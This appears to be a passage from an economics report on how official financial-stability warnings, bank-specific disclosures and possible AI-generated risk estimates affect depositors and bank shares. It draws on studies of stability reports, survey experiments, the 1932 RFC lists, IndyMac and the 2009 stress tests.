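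They find that the agency is fully honest only when its reputation is moderate. It downplays threats when its reputation is low and sometimes exaggerates them when its reputation is high. Silence from a distrusted agency may therefore conceal a threat it knows about. Automatically publishing whatever the model produced would remove the temptation to downplay or exaggerate, but it would also publish the model's mistakes.

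False alarms can quickly damage an authority's reputation. Suppose depositors think there is a 70% chance that the authority has a good model, whose alarms are right 90% of the time, and a 30% chance that it has a poor one, whose alarms are right half the time. They would give its first alarm a 78% chance of being right. After one false alarm, they would give the next a 63% chance, and after two, 53%.

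Depositors would often judge the model on misleading evidence, because a warning that saves a bank looks like a false alarm and one that causes a run looks correct. Over time, people might learn to ignore useful warnings and trust harmful ones.

Officials who worry about their reputations may prefer to say nothing. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people were reluctant to warn of unlikely but large risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of analysts who choose when to make a prediction. In the model, any prediction hurts an analyst's reputation in the short run, a late one hurts it more, and staying silent slowly improves it. If the same is true of central banks, they will tend not to warn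 of failures, the error that makes their silence least reassuring.

The public may not distinguish false alarms from missed events. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran a laboratory experiment on how much people would pay for imperfect warnings. The results best fit a rule of thumb that treats both errors alike. After a false alarm, depositors who think this way might stop trusting the absence of a warning, even if the model had never missed a bank failure.

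Strictly, Basak and Zhou's alert should be issued only when the bank is certain to fail, but a real model gives only probabilities. In *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, Sarlin and von Schweinitz describe the threshold for a warning as a measure of how willing policymakers are to issue a false alarm rather than miss a crisis. An official who considers a missed crisis nine times as bad as a false alarm should warn when the probability of a crisis reaches 10%, but an official who issued a public alert at that level would be telling depositors to leave a bank that would probably have survived.

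Many early-warning models use the threshold that would have worked best on past data, and Sarlin and von Schweinitz note that this threshold is unstable as new data arrive. The instability would be a particular problem for public alerts, because a bank with a 12% risk might trigger an alert one year and not the next, although nothing about the bank had changed. Depositors would not know how much risk a bank could have without triggering an alert. Sarlin and von Schweinitz propose either building the authority's preferences into the estimation of the model or fixing the threshold in advance according to those preferences alone. If the authority published a threshold fixed in advance, depositors would know that any bank without an alert had an estimated risk below it, although they would still have to judge whether the model's estimates were any good.

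## How markets and savers respond to general warnings

Most official warnings describe a danger to the whole financial system without naming individual banks. In May 2026, for instance, the ECB warned that asset prices still looked stretched by historical standards, leaving markets vulnerable to a sharp fall.

Such general warnings are common. More than 60 countries publish a financial stability report (FSR) at least once a year, according to *Have FSRs got news for you?* (Sowerbutts, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019). Researchers therefore have hundreds of cases to check for a reaction, though people wrote the warnings in all the studies below.

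### How bank shares move after a report

The largest study, *Central bank communication on financial stability* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2014), covers more than 1,000 reports and speeches by 37 central banks over 14 years. An earlier version (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2011) gives the detailed figures of 367 reports and 768 speeches or interviews by central bank governors between 1996 and September 2009.

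A computer program scored the tone of each text by counting optimistic and pessimistic words. For reports it scored the overview, and for speeches the newswire stories, since those were what traders saw. The researchers called the top third of scores optimistic and the bottom third pessimistic. A "pessimistic" report was therefore gloomier than most, but it may have been much milder than a warning that harm has become more likely. The program also ignored context, so it could incorrectly score a sentence about a danger that had passed.

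To find out whether a report moved the market, the researchers had to estimate what the market would have done without it. Their model predicts the daily return on a country's financial stocks from world financial stocks, the day of the week, and the country's own recent returns, volatility and price level. They fitted it to days with no report or speech within 60 days on either side. The excess return is the actual return minus the predicted one.

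On the day of release, shares moved an average of 0.27% in the direction of the report's tone. This grew to 1.27% over 25 trading days, or about five weeks. The table shows what happened over those 25 days after each kind of communication.

| | Average excess return | Cases in which volatility fell |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic reports | +2.18% | 54% |
| Neutral reports | +0.69% | 55% |
| Pessimistic reports | −0.28% | 60% |
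| Optimistic speeches | +2.02% | 48% |
| Neutral speeches | −0.42% | 56% |
| Pessimistic speeches | +0.04% | 48% |

Good news seems to have moved bank shares much more than bad news. The 2014 article also reports significant and possibly long-lasting gains after optimistic reports and no such effect after pessimistic ones. But the 2011 figures suggest that pessimistic reports had a brief effect. Three trading days after a pessimistic report, financial stocks were on average 0.75% below the model's prediction, and they had underperformed it in about 60% of cases. The average is too noisy to rule out zero effect, and the gap had disappeared after 20 days.

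Optimistic reports probably raised share prices by less than 3.1%, the amount by which shares beat the model's prediction after 55 trading days. Shares also beat the prediction by 2.1% after neutral reports, which shouldn't have moved them much. Investors may have feared worse and found a neutral report reassuring, or the model's predictions may have been too low in the months after a report. The combined figure of 1.27% is more trustworthy because it counts a fall after a pessimistic report as a plus and a rise as a minus, so an error that affects optimistic and pessimistic reports alike largely cancels out.

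Even the combined figure depends on how the researchers measured tone. When they used a different coding, designed to capture how surprising each text was, the 25-day effect dropped to 0.72%. An earlier draft, *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2010), put the one-month effect at 2%.

Market volatility tended to fall after reports, but over 25 days it did so in only 56% of cases. The fall was largest after pessimistic reports, which is some evidence against the worry that gloomy official statements unsettle markets. But markets had been unusually volatile before those reports, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

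### Scheduled reports and unscheduled speeches

Central banks publish their reports on dates fixed in advance, but governors can choose when to speak, and they spoke more in bad times. Financial stocks had lost 2.2% on average in the 20 trading days before a speech, but had gained 0.9% before ordinary days. The most optimistic speeches tended to follow the largest losses, although this difference could be due to chance. Some of the gains after optimistic speeches may therefore be rebounds. The model includes the recent trend in prices to allow for this, but nobody can check how well it predicts a recovery in the middle of a panic.

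During the financial crisis, the stock market's response shifted from reports to optimistic speeches. Born and colleagues date the crisis from September 2007, when depositors ran on the British bank Northern Rock. Before then, reports moved share prices by 2.1% over 25 days in the direction of their tone, but during the crisis they had no systematic effect. Excess returns after optimistic speeches were 0.8% before the crisis, which could be chance, and 3.6% during it. Volatility also rose after the optimistic speeches made during the crisis, so the speeches don't seem to have calmed the market.

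The researchers' explanation is that a governor's decision to speak is itself news. Investors know that a report is coming, so only its content can surprise them. If the same applies to AI models, an authority that published a model's estimates every quarter could expect a milder reaction than one that published them only when the model detected danger. Investors would infer from an unscheduled alert that the authority thought the matter too urgent to wait.

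Born and colleagues also looked at why share prices moved after official reports. They found little sign that interest rates changed after the reports, so investors were probably not reacting to hints about rates. They concluded that reports mainly work by giving investors a shared view of the risks, much as the theory of public signals would predict. That is plausible, but investors could have reacted the same way if each had learned something new and given no thought to the others.

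### Why the Bank of England's reports seem to move nothing

Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues (2019) found no such reaction in Britain, in the Bank of England working paper that Sowerbutts and colleagues describe. They examined the shares of 73 British banks and other financial firms, along with the cost of insuring against default on their debt. On average, the firms' shares had no abnormal returns when the Bank published its financial stability report.

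The team used 16 reports from December 2010 to June 2018. They estimated how financial shares normally move with the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, and calculated excess returns for the days after each report. They then did the same for randomly chosen days without a report. If the reports affected share prices, the excess returns after them should have been unusually large, positive or negative, compared with those for the random days.

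On 15 of the 16 report dates, bank share returns fell within the middle 90% of returns on ordinary days. Chance alone would put one or two of 16 ordinary days outside that range. The exception was the July 2016 report, which came out just after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The vote had changed how bank shares moved with the rest of the market, so Sowerbutts and colleagues draw no conclusion from that date.

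These results don't really contradict the larger study. Across all countries in that study, shares had moved in the direction of a report's tone 57% of the time after 25 days. At that rate, about nine of the 16 British reports would fit the pattern, compared with eight by chance, which is too small a difference to detect. The British study also covered only the first few days after each report, whereas the effect in the larger study took weeks to build up and was less than half as large in advanced economies as in emerging ones.

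Investors may also have known what the reports would say. Harris and colleagues found that they could partly predict both the tone of a report and the policies in it. In July 2017, for instance, the Bank raised the extra capital that banks must hold against loan losses to 0.5% of their risk-weighted assets. It also said it expected to raise the figure to 1% in November, so investors had advance notice of that increase when it came.

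A predictable announcement can affect prices before it is made. If investors sold bank shares in July because they expected the November increase, an event study of November would find nothing, even though the Bank's words had already moved prices. Sowerbutts and colleagues mention two other possibilities, that investors need more than a few days to work out what a complicated report means, or that its consequences are too spread out to affect the price of any one group of shares. They see no good statistical way to choose between these explanations.

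Predictability could make the effect of AI warnings even harder to measure. The ECB's researchers have described the articles, prompts and language model behind SPOT, their index of possible crisis triggers. An investment fund with access to the same newspaper archive could run a close copy and trade on the result before the ECB published it. The official release would then appear to have no effect, although traders had been acting on the model's output for days.

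### What savers do when a central bank warns them

Stock prices reflect the behavior of professional investors more than that of ordinary savers. In *Toothless tiger with claws?*, a discussion paper from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl (2021) tested how a warning affects individuals. They gave a randomly chosen group a central bank's warning about financial stability and compared their answers with those of people who had not received it. Because the group was chosen at random, the warning is the likely cause of any systematic difference in the answers.

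People who read the warning thought a financial crisis more likely and wanted to hold fewer risky assets. Beutel and colleagues attributed the second effect to a lower expected Sharpe ratio, which is the extra return an investment offers over a safe one, divided by its volatility. If an investor expects shares to return 6% with a volatility of 20%, and a safe deposit pays 2%, the expected Sharpe ratio is 4 / 20, or 0.2. If a warning leads the investor to expect a return of 5% and a volatility of 25%, the ratio falls to 3 / 25, or 0.12. People in the experiment likewise expected lower returns and a greater risk of a large loss.

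Savers also chose to put a smaller share of their savings in riskier banks. A general warning can therefore move money away from particular banks without naming any. Savers judge which banks are risky from what they know about interest rates, rumors or past trouble. If they judge correctly, the warning moves savings to sounder banks, but if many of them wrongly suspect the same sound bank, that bank could lose deposits.

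In ordinary life, most savers would never have seen the warning. Andersson (2017), in *Central bank communication and financial stability*, reports that people downloaded the full ECB *Financial Stability Review* of November 2016 3,121 times, in a currency area of more than 300 million people. Many more would have heard about the warning from the news, but usually in a sentence or two that an editor had chosen.

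Jansen (2025), in *What should we say, when we talk about financial stability*, names the Bundesbank experiment as the one exception to a general neglect of how central banks talk to the public about financial stability. Central banks have tried harder to explain monetary policy, with modest results. In one Dutch survey from a period of low inflation, more than a quarter of households were comfortable not being well informed about it. Jansen adds that central bank statements change people's inflation expectations mainly in controlled experiments, and their effect elsewhere is uncertain. Experiments measure how a warning affects people who read it, so they will overstate its effect on a population that mostly doesn't read it.

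### Alarm and reassurance after Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after losing more than $40 billion of deposits on 9 March 2023. During the scare that followed, Sandri and colleagues (2023), in *Keep calm and bank on*, asked about 6,000 American households how likely they were to withdraw deposits out of fear that their bank might fail. The polling company YouGov ran the survey from 28 April to 6 May, according to the study's trial registration (Coibion 2023, *Bank runs and public communication*).

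YouGov randomly assigned people to a control group, which received no information, or to one of four other groups of about 1,000 each. One group read about the collapse, one read a statement by President Biden expressing confidence in American banks, one read a similar statement by Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell, and one read about federal deposit insurance. Everyone answered the question about withdrawals before and after.

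News of the collapse made people more likely to withdraw money, but only if they hadn't already heard about the bank. They thought their own bank more likely to fail and expected to lose more if it did. On ProMarket, the researchers equate the change to a drop in deposits of about 2.5%. Powell's statement made people who hadn't heard it before less likely to withdraw, by about as much. Biden's statement reassured only Democrats. Information about deposit insurance worked best on people who had thought the insurance covered little or nothing.

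The 2.5% figure measures intended withdrawals, and people don't always do what they tell a pollster, so the researchers compared it with real behavior. About a third of households had heard of Silicon Valley Bank, which implies withdrawals of about 0.8% (a third of 2.5%) across all households. Deposits in American banks fell by 0.7% between 8 and 15 March.

The close match may be partly luck. The survey asked only households, but the fall in deposits includes money moved by companies, which had been the main depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. Sandri and colleagues also found that households would put the withdrawn money mainly into other banks and cash. Moving money to another bank weakens the first bank but doesn't reduce total deposits in the banking system.

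The timing may also have affected the answers, because First Republic, another Californian bank, failed on 1 May, in the middle of the survey. This shouldn't bias the comparison between groups, since all of them were exposed to the news, but people might have responded less strongly in a quieter week. The researchers also registered the experiment in August, more than three months after it had ended, so the registration is not evidence that they chose their main measures before seeing the data.

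Reassurance was much weaker in practice than in the survey because only about one in five people knew of the Federal Reserve's statements. If each of them kept 2.5% more in the bank, the statements would have preserved about 0.5% of deposits, compared with the 0.8% that the news drove away. This rough calculation assumes the statements worked as well on television as in a questionnaire. The statements also may not have reassured the same people the news had frightened, so nervous savers could start a run even if the average saver felt calm.

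The survey tested official reassurance rather than an official warning, and the alarm came from news of a bank failure. It still suggests that the source of a statement matters. Biden and Powell both expressed confidence in the same banks in the same month, yet whether people believed Biden depended on their politics. An AI warning published under a central bank's name might share the bank's credibility, but could lose much of that credibility if the public associated the model with one party or company.

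### When the official forecast is too cheerful

An authority that publishes a model's risk estimates will publish low ones as well as high ones, and the stock market evidence suggests that investors respond more to good news than to bad. A wrongly low estimate can also do harm, though more slowly than a run.

Beaudry and Willems (2022), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, studied growth forecasts by the International Monetary Fund. A mission chief leads the Fund's work on each country, and some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others. Countries that happened to get an optimist received rosier forecasts than their prospects justified, which let Beaudry and Willems separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the countries' own circumstances. They found that excessive optimism made later recessions and problems with budgets and foreign payments more likely,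 apparently because governments and private borrowers took on more debt.

The argument assumes that the Fund did not assign optimistic chiefs to countries already heading for trouble. Optimistic chiefs might also give different policy advice, which could affect a country's economy whatever they forecast. But the proposed mechanism is plausible, because a government that expects fast growth has good reason to borrow against it.

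Publishing a low estimate of crisis risk can therefore be self-defeating, because it may encourage lending that makes a crisis more likely, perhaps years later. Financial stability reports became steadily more optimistic after 2000, and their optimism peaked in early 2006, about a year and a half before the run on Northern Rock. Born and colleagues take the decline in optimism after that peak as a sign that central banks partly anticipated the crisis. A less flattering reading is that central banks were most reassuring while lenders were making the dangerous loans. The data cannot show whether that reassurance encouraged any of the lending.

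This means that a model's missed crises may do more harm than a count of its errors suggests. It also makes the effect of publishing a forecast harder to measure, because a forecast that raises bank shares this month and borrowing over the next three years could look harmless in an event study.

### From average reactions to a run

The measured effects of general warnings are small. A move of about 1% in bank shares over a month, or even a 2.5% withdrawal of deposits, would not make the example bank from the discussion of runs fail, because it kept a fifth of its deposits in cash. This suggests that people respond so weakly to most general warnings that a central bank can publish its model's estimate for the whole system with little or no correction.

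An average can hide a rare disaster, however. Even if none of the 367 reports in the large study set off a run, the usual formula for events that have not yet happened would allow a chance of up to about 0.8% per report. With 60 reports a year around the world, that could mean a run roughly every two years. Financial stability reports are almost certainly safer than that, but a few hundred releases without a run would be too few to prove it.

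The reports in the sample were also the ones that central banks thought safe to publish. Born and colleagues cite the economist Alex Cukierman, who argues that a central bank should stay quiet when it privately knows of trouble in part of the financial system, because disclosure could start a run. If central banks follow this advice, the most dangerous warnings are missing from the data. If a system published a model's output automatically, no official would withhold those warnings, so they could cause larger reactions than any in the historical record.

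Surveys give information to people one at a time, so they can measure how a warning changes someone's own view of the banks, but they cannot recreate the worry about what everyone else will do. That worry caused most of the reaction in the earlier example of a public estimate. If real savers react similarly, a survey will miss most of the reaction to a truly public alarm, even though it overstates how many people would notice an ordinary report.

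Researchers could combine the two methods by surveying savers just before and after a scheduled report, then checking bank transfers to see whether those who said they would move money did so. They would still learn little about how savers behave in a crisis unless one started that week.

### Testing the effect of an AI label

Beutel and Sandri and their colleagues tested official statements from people or institutions, and neither study varied whether an AI model had produced them. Their method would work well for testing whether that matters. Researchers could show one group a warning attributed to a central bank's economists, a second group the same warning attributed to the bank's AI model, and a third group no warning. If the first two groups responded alike, researchers could apply the evidence from human warnings to AI warnings with much more confidence.

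The study would have to be large. If 10% of savers planned to move money without a warning and 14% did after a warning from economists, groups of about 1,000, the size Sandri and colleagues used, would usually be enough to detect the difference. But if the AI label reduced the figure from 14% to 13%, a quarter of the warning's effect, the study would need about 18,000 people in each group to detect the change reliably. A smaller study might find no difference between the labels even if one existed.

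The wording of the label would also matter. Savers might treat a figure as routine if it is labeled "the central bank's model estimates", but as an emergency if the label is "an AI system has warned". A third version could say that officials reviewed the model's estimate before publication. Comparing all three would help to separate trust in the institution from trust in the model. Researchers should also repeat the test after participants have seen the model make a mistake, because savers may be more or less forgiving of a computer's false alarm than of an economist's.

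## What happened when official information singled out banks

General warnings leave savers to guess which banks are in danger, but when officials name a bank, many of its depositors may leave. Weak banks often lose deposits anyway, so withdrawals after an announcement don't prove that the announcement caused them. To tell whether it did, researchers need to compare the named bank with a similar one that officials didn't name. A few such comparisons exist, mostly by accident.

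### A clerk publishes a secret list

In February 1932 the US government opened the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) to lend to struggling banks and other firms. The RFC kept its borrowers' names secret and used codes in its messages to them. In July, Congress required it to report its new borrowers every month. President Hoover considered vetoing the law, but the Senate majority leader assured him that nobody would release the names without congressional approval. On 22 August, while Congress was away, the clerk of the House of Representatives, South Trimble, released the first report anyway, and the *New York Times* printed it.

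Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, point out that Trimble published every name he had, so he can't have picked out the banks that looked weakest. His report covered loans that the RFC approved from 21 to 31 July. A bank that got its loan on 21 July therefore appeared in the newspaper, but one that got the same loan a day earlier did not.

*Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) used this accident to compare listed banks with borrowers left off the lists, and found that depositors withdrew more from the listed banks. *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) reports that a 2015 version of Anbil's study put the loss at 5–7% of the deposit-to-asset ratio.

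Deposits may have fallen by more than the ratio of deposits to assets did. If a bank with assets of 100 and deposits of 65 pays out 10 to depositors from its assets, it has 90 in assets and 55 in deposits. The ratio drops from 65% to 61.1%, a relative fall of 6%, while deposits fall by 15%. If the bank borrowed the 10 instead, its assets would stay at 100, and the ratio and deposits would both fall by 15%.

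Both groups had borrowed from the RFC, so the weakness that leads a bank to seek an emergency loan can't explain the difference. Publication caused the extra withdrawals. But it also gave depositors accurate information, since a bank that has just taken an emergency loan is probably riskier than they had thought. The comparison doesn't separate depositors who withdrew because of that information from those who withdrew because they expected others to.

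Trimble released four more lists by late January 1933, but these are a poorer test because they included loans that the RFC approved after the August leak, when a bank had to be fairly desperate to risk seeing its name in print. They also included earlier loans of more than $100,000, which probably went mainly to larger banks. In a 2017 draft of *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, Anbil found that the stigma faded for banks on the early lists after later lists named others. Depositors may have come to see an RFC loan as ordinary.

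Researchers still disagree about how much the lists damaged the banking system as a whole. Vossmeyer cites a 2001 study by Joseph Mason that found that publishing the lists had positive effects. Many historians blamed the lists for helping to cause the panic of early 1933, but Wigmore (1987) puts more weight on demands for gold, driven partly by expectations that Franklin Roosevelt would devalue the dollar. Anbil's result doesn't settle the disagreement, because if savers moved their money from listed banks to unlisted ones, the gap between the two groups would widen even though the system had lost nothing.

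### How the lists changed who borrowed

Banks also reacted to the lists. Vossmeyer counted requests to the RFC in Alabama, Arkansas, Michigan, Mississippi and Tennessee. An average of 3.45 new banks a day applied for help before 22 August, and 0.60 a day from then until the end of 1933. Some of this drop would have happened anyway, since the banks that most needed help had probably applied early. Existing borrowers kept applying, and total requests, including renewals, fell only from 4.71 to 4.03 a day.

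Banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve could also borrow from its discount window, which kept borrowers' names secret. Anbil and Vossmeyer, in *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities*, studied national banks in the southeastern states. After the leak, 88 of them borrowed only from the discount window, while 44 that had stayed off the leaked list went to the RFC. The two groups' accounts were similar at the end of 1931. Two years later, the RFC borrowers' ratio of Treasury securities to deposits was about 12 percentage points lower than the other group's. Anbil and Vossmeyer conclude that stronger banks had moved to the discount window and weaker ones had stayed with the RFC.

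Measuring a bank's strength by its Treasury securities is a little circular, because the discount window took them as collateral, so a bank that planned to borrow there had a reason to hold them. But the conclusion is plausible, because a bank without good collateral had nowhere else to borrow.

If it is right, publication made an RFC loan a stronger sign of trouble. Before the leak, a loan was only modest evidence, because strong and weak banks both used the RFC. Afterward, banks that had a choice stayed away. A risk model trained on the earlier loans would have underestimated the risk of banks that borrowed from the RFC in 1933. Retraining would have raised those banks' risk ratings, and publishing the new ratings would have led even more banks to avoid the RFC.

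The listed banks also cut lending. In their 2017 paper, Anbil and Vossmeyer estimate that loans at listed banks fell by 15.3 percentage points relative to banks that used only the discount window, compared with 5.5 points at banks that kept borrowing from the RFC. The larger decline at listed banks is what one would expect if withdrawals had forced them to call in loans, which Diamond and Dybvig regard as the main damage from a run.

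### The order in which banks reopened

In March 1933 the federal government closed every bank in the country for four days and said only solvent ones would reopen. Some reopened at once and others days or weeks later, which gave the public a rough official ranking of the banks.

Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that deposits grew faster at the banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened later. The stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade. If depositors had been responding only to real weakness, the stronger banks would not have fallen behind. The study is some of the clearest evidence that an official signal can send deposits toward weaker banks.

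Money moved between banks and between the communities they served, but Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable effect on how fast those communities recovered from the Depression.

### IndyMac and the senator's letter

IndyMac is the best-known modern example of a warning that preceded a run. On 26 June 2008 Charles Schumer, a New York senator on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to two federal regulators about the California lender. According to KPBS's *Senator's Warning May Have Doomed IndyMac*, he warned that large withdrawals "could leave the firm in a disastrous financial situation". The letter became public, and depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. That was about 7% of IndyMac's deposits at the end of March, which The New York Sun's *Schumer Denies Remarks Caused IndyMac's Failure* puts at $19.06 billion.

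IndyMac's supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, closed the bank on 11 July. In its announcement, *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), the agency called the run that followed Schumer's letter the "immediate cause" of the closure. Schumer replied that everything in the letter was already public, and compared the agency's complaint to blaming a fire on the person who calls 911.

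Each of them had an interest in blaming the other. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) is more useful because its auditors could read the supervisor's files. They put the withdrawals at $1.55 billion and concluded that the run affected when the bank failed, but that the underlying cause was how unsafely its managers had run it. IndyMac had often lent without checking borrowers' incomes. By May 2008 it was stuck with $11.2 billion of mortgages outside the standard guidelines, and 12.2% of them were at least 90 days overdue.

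The strongest evidence that Schumer's letter was not the main cause predates it. In March 2008, staff at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) calculated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion of new money to avoid failing. The Office of Thrift Supervision claimed that potential investors had lost interest after the letter. An official cited one investment firm, but its head told the auditors that the firm had never been seriously interested and that the letter had played no part in its decision.

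The size of the losses also suggests that IndyMac was insolvent as well as short of cash. At the end of 2008 the FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund $10.7 billion. Even if IndyMac had sold assets at half their true value to raise $1.55 billion for its depositors, it would have lost only $1.55 billion on the sales, about a seventh of that cost. The estimate may include damage from the closure and from the fall in house prices that autumn, but the run could hardly have caused most of the loss.

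John Reich, the head of the Office of Thrift Supervision, admitted that nobody would ever know whether IndyMac would have failed without the run. It probably would have, but later. Without the letter, a forecast of failure within a year would probably still have come true, but a forecast of failure by mid-July probably would not have.

Schumer's reply that he had revealed nothing new doesn't fully answer the criticism, because in the theory of public signals an announcement can start a run even if everyone already knows the facts in it. A letter from a senator on the banking committee was also likely to alarm people who would have ignored the same facts in the bank's accounts.

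The run then produced a second warning. Early in its last week, IndyMac told the securities regulator that it was suffering "elevated levels of withdrawals", and its share price fell. A man in Ventura noticed the fall and persuaded a local charity to take out its $250,000 the day before the bank closed, according to KPBS. Any AI model that used share prices would probably have raised its estimate of the danger at about the same time.

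Withdrawing money was sensible for anyone with more than $100,000 in the bank, the limit of deposit insurance at the time. The FDIC repaid half of the uninsured deposits, but about 10,000 people still lost a total of $270 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IndyMac's shuffle ran over depositors*. Schumer's letter may have saved the people who acted on it from such losses, but it also made the bank fail sooner, which gave other depositors less time to withdraw their money.

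### Why naming weak banks in 2009 did not cause a panic

In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results of a test of whether the 19 largest US bank holding companies could survive a worse recession than expected. It gave far more detail than Schumer's letter had, reporting that ten of the companies were short of capital and by how much. Investors were already nervous about banks because Lehman Brothers had collapsed eight months earlier. Yet no run followed, and the banks went on to raise $100 billion from shareholders.

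Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but learned the size of each gap from the test. Shares did worse at banks whose gaps were larger than investors had expected. Peristiani and colleagues nevertheless think the test helped to calm the panic, because it replaced vague fears with figures.

The money available to cover shortfalls was probably at least as important. A bank with a shortfall had to raise the missing capital, and the US Treasury had promised to supply it if investors wouldn't. Only one of the 19 banks, Ally Financial, needed the Treasury's capital.

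In the earlier example of a bank with bad loans, the bank would have 92 and owe depositors 105 if they all waited. Publishing that gap of 13 without offering support would give them a reason to withdraw their money. If the government put in 13, the bank could pay everyone who waited in full, so a depositor who expected the others to stay could stay too. The bank could still run out of cash in a panic, but in 2009 deposit insurance and central bank lending offered some protection against that.

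Since then the Federal Reserve has tested the largest banks regularly, giving researchers more cases to study. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests*, show why an ordinary event study can miss the effect. If good results raise one bank's shares by 3% and bad results lower another's by 3%, the average change is zero, even though investors have learned a lot about both banks. The researchers therefore also averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their direction.

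The working paper *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2015) covers nine announcements from 2009 to 2015. Over the three days around each one, the tested banks' share returns differed, up or down, by an average of 2.75% from what the market's movements would predict. This gap was significantly larger than in the months before, and trading was heavier than usual. The gap was larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. Shares in large banks that the Federal Reserve had not tested also moved, which suggests that investors used the results to judge similar banks.

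But averaging rises and falls together, the tested banks' shares rose by 0.87%. After 2009, the cost of insuring against a bank's default moved no more than it did on ordinary days. *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, by Ahnert and colleagues, found a similar pattern in American and European tests. Its share price data include 361 passes and only 31 fails. Overall, the gains from passes outweighed the losses from fails, although failing could hurt an individual bank's shares a good deal.

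These studies measure share prices, so they offer only indirect evidence about depositors. Many depositors may have assumed that the government would never let the largest banks fail, whatever the results. Flannery and colleagues also note that most of the tests took place in fairly calm times and that few banks failed them. The only test in the middle of a crisis was backed by Treasury money. Using the stress tests as proof that authorities can safely name weak banks therefore relies heavily on a single announcement in May 2009.

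### When regulators withheld the accounts

If naming weak banks drives depositors away, hiding information might keep them. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2020) tests this using New York banks, which normally had to print summaries of their accounts in local newspapers. After the bank closures of March 1933, the state regulator decided that depositors were still "panic-stricken" and, for two years, stopped collecting and publishing the accounts of the banks it supervised. The federal regulator, which supervised national banks in the same towns, soon resumed publishing theirs.

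Depositors could no longer see the state banks' accounts, but Anderson and Copeland could, because the publisher Rand McNally had collected them for a directory it sold to bankers. They compared how deposits changed at state and national banks. Both lost deposits in 1933, but the state banks lost less, and ended up with about 4% more than if their deposits had fallen at the same rate as the national banks'.

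Other differences between the two kinds of bank don't seem to explain this. Deposits at state and national banks had moved together before 1933. The result was similar for state banks that could borrow from the Federal Reserve and those that could not. In neighboring New Jersey, Anderson and Copeland found no such gap between state and national banks.

The gap disappeared in 1934. New York was still withholding the state banks' accounts, but federal deposit insurance had begun in January, so most savers no longer had much reason to care what the accounts showed. This suggests that protecting depositors matters more than choosing what to tell them, though part of the change may have come from the end of the panic at about the same time.

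Anderson and Copeland conclude that withholding information about individual banks can help stop runs in a crisis. Their evidence supports this for banks that the government had just allowed to reopen as solvent, but it is a poor argument for hiding the accounts of insolvent banks. A 4% gap in deposits doesn't show whether depositors who stayed because the newspaper printed no figures were right to do so.

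*Fighting Crises*, a theoretical paper by Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez, explains how secrecy about emergency loans could protect even banks that don't borrow. If depositors know that the central bank has exchanged good bonds for bad assets at some banks, but not at which ones, they will think somewhat better of every bank. Borrowers would lose this protection if their names came out. According to the American Economic Association, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar reason in 2009 for not naming emergency borrowers during the crisis. That year, the Fed also published the capital shortfalls of the largest banks.

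Disclosing banks' capital shortfalls was compatible with withholding the names of emergency borrowers. Officials stated the size of each shortfall, required the bank to fill it and promised money, whereas depositors who learned an emergency borrower's name would have known only that the bank had been in trouble.

### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in how surprising the information was, how precise it was, who released it and what support stood behind it.

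| | Surprise | Precision | Authority | Support | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC lists, 1932 | High, after a promise of secrecy | Names of borrowers, no estimate of risk | House clerk releasing official records | RFC loans, but no federal deposit insurance | Listed banks lost more deposits |
| IndyMac, 2008 | High | One bank, no probability | A senator, not the supervisor | Insurance up to $100,000 | About 7% of deposits left in 11 business days |
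| Stress test, 2009 | Low, since the date and method were public | Each bank's gap in dollars | Federal Reserve | Treasury capital | Banks raised $100 billion |
| New York, 1933 | A policy of publishing nothing | None | State regulator | Official approval to reopen, then insurance | State banks kept about 4% more deposits until insurance began |

These cases are too few to isolate any one factor. The 2009 test was the least surprising, the most precise and the best funded, and any of the three could explain its calm outcome. Authority alone seems to offer little safety, since the federal government's decisions about reopening banks in March 1933 still moved deposits away from sound ones.

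The case for support is the strongest because New York's information policy and its banks stayed the same from 1933 to 1934, but the policy's effect disappeared once the government insured the banks' depositors.

### What this implies for an AI ranking of weak banks

No central bank or other authority has published an AI model's ranking of banks from safest to weakest, so any prediction of its effects has to be based on people's past warnings and decisions. A ranking would be worse than any of these in one respect, because it always puts some bank last, even when every bank is sound. An authority that isn't ranking banks can announce that none has a capital shortfall.

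Which banks landed at the bottom of the ranking would also depend partly on luck. If the model's errors varied as much from bank to bank as the banks' true weakness, and both followed a bell curve, only about five of the ten banks it ranked lowest would be among the ten weakest. The other five would be in the position of the sound banks that reopened late in 1933, and there is no reason to think their depositors would be more forgiving.

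Owners would have trouble responding usefully to a ranking. In 2009 a bank could close its gap by raising a stated sum. A bank in 97th place has no such target, and if all 100 banks raised more capital, three would still rank below it or level with it. A dollar shortfall would give owners an amount to raise and the government an amount to guarantee, but the model would then have to estimate losses in a downturn, which is harder than ranking banks.

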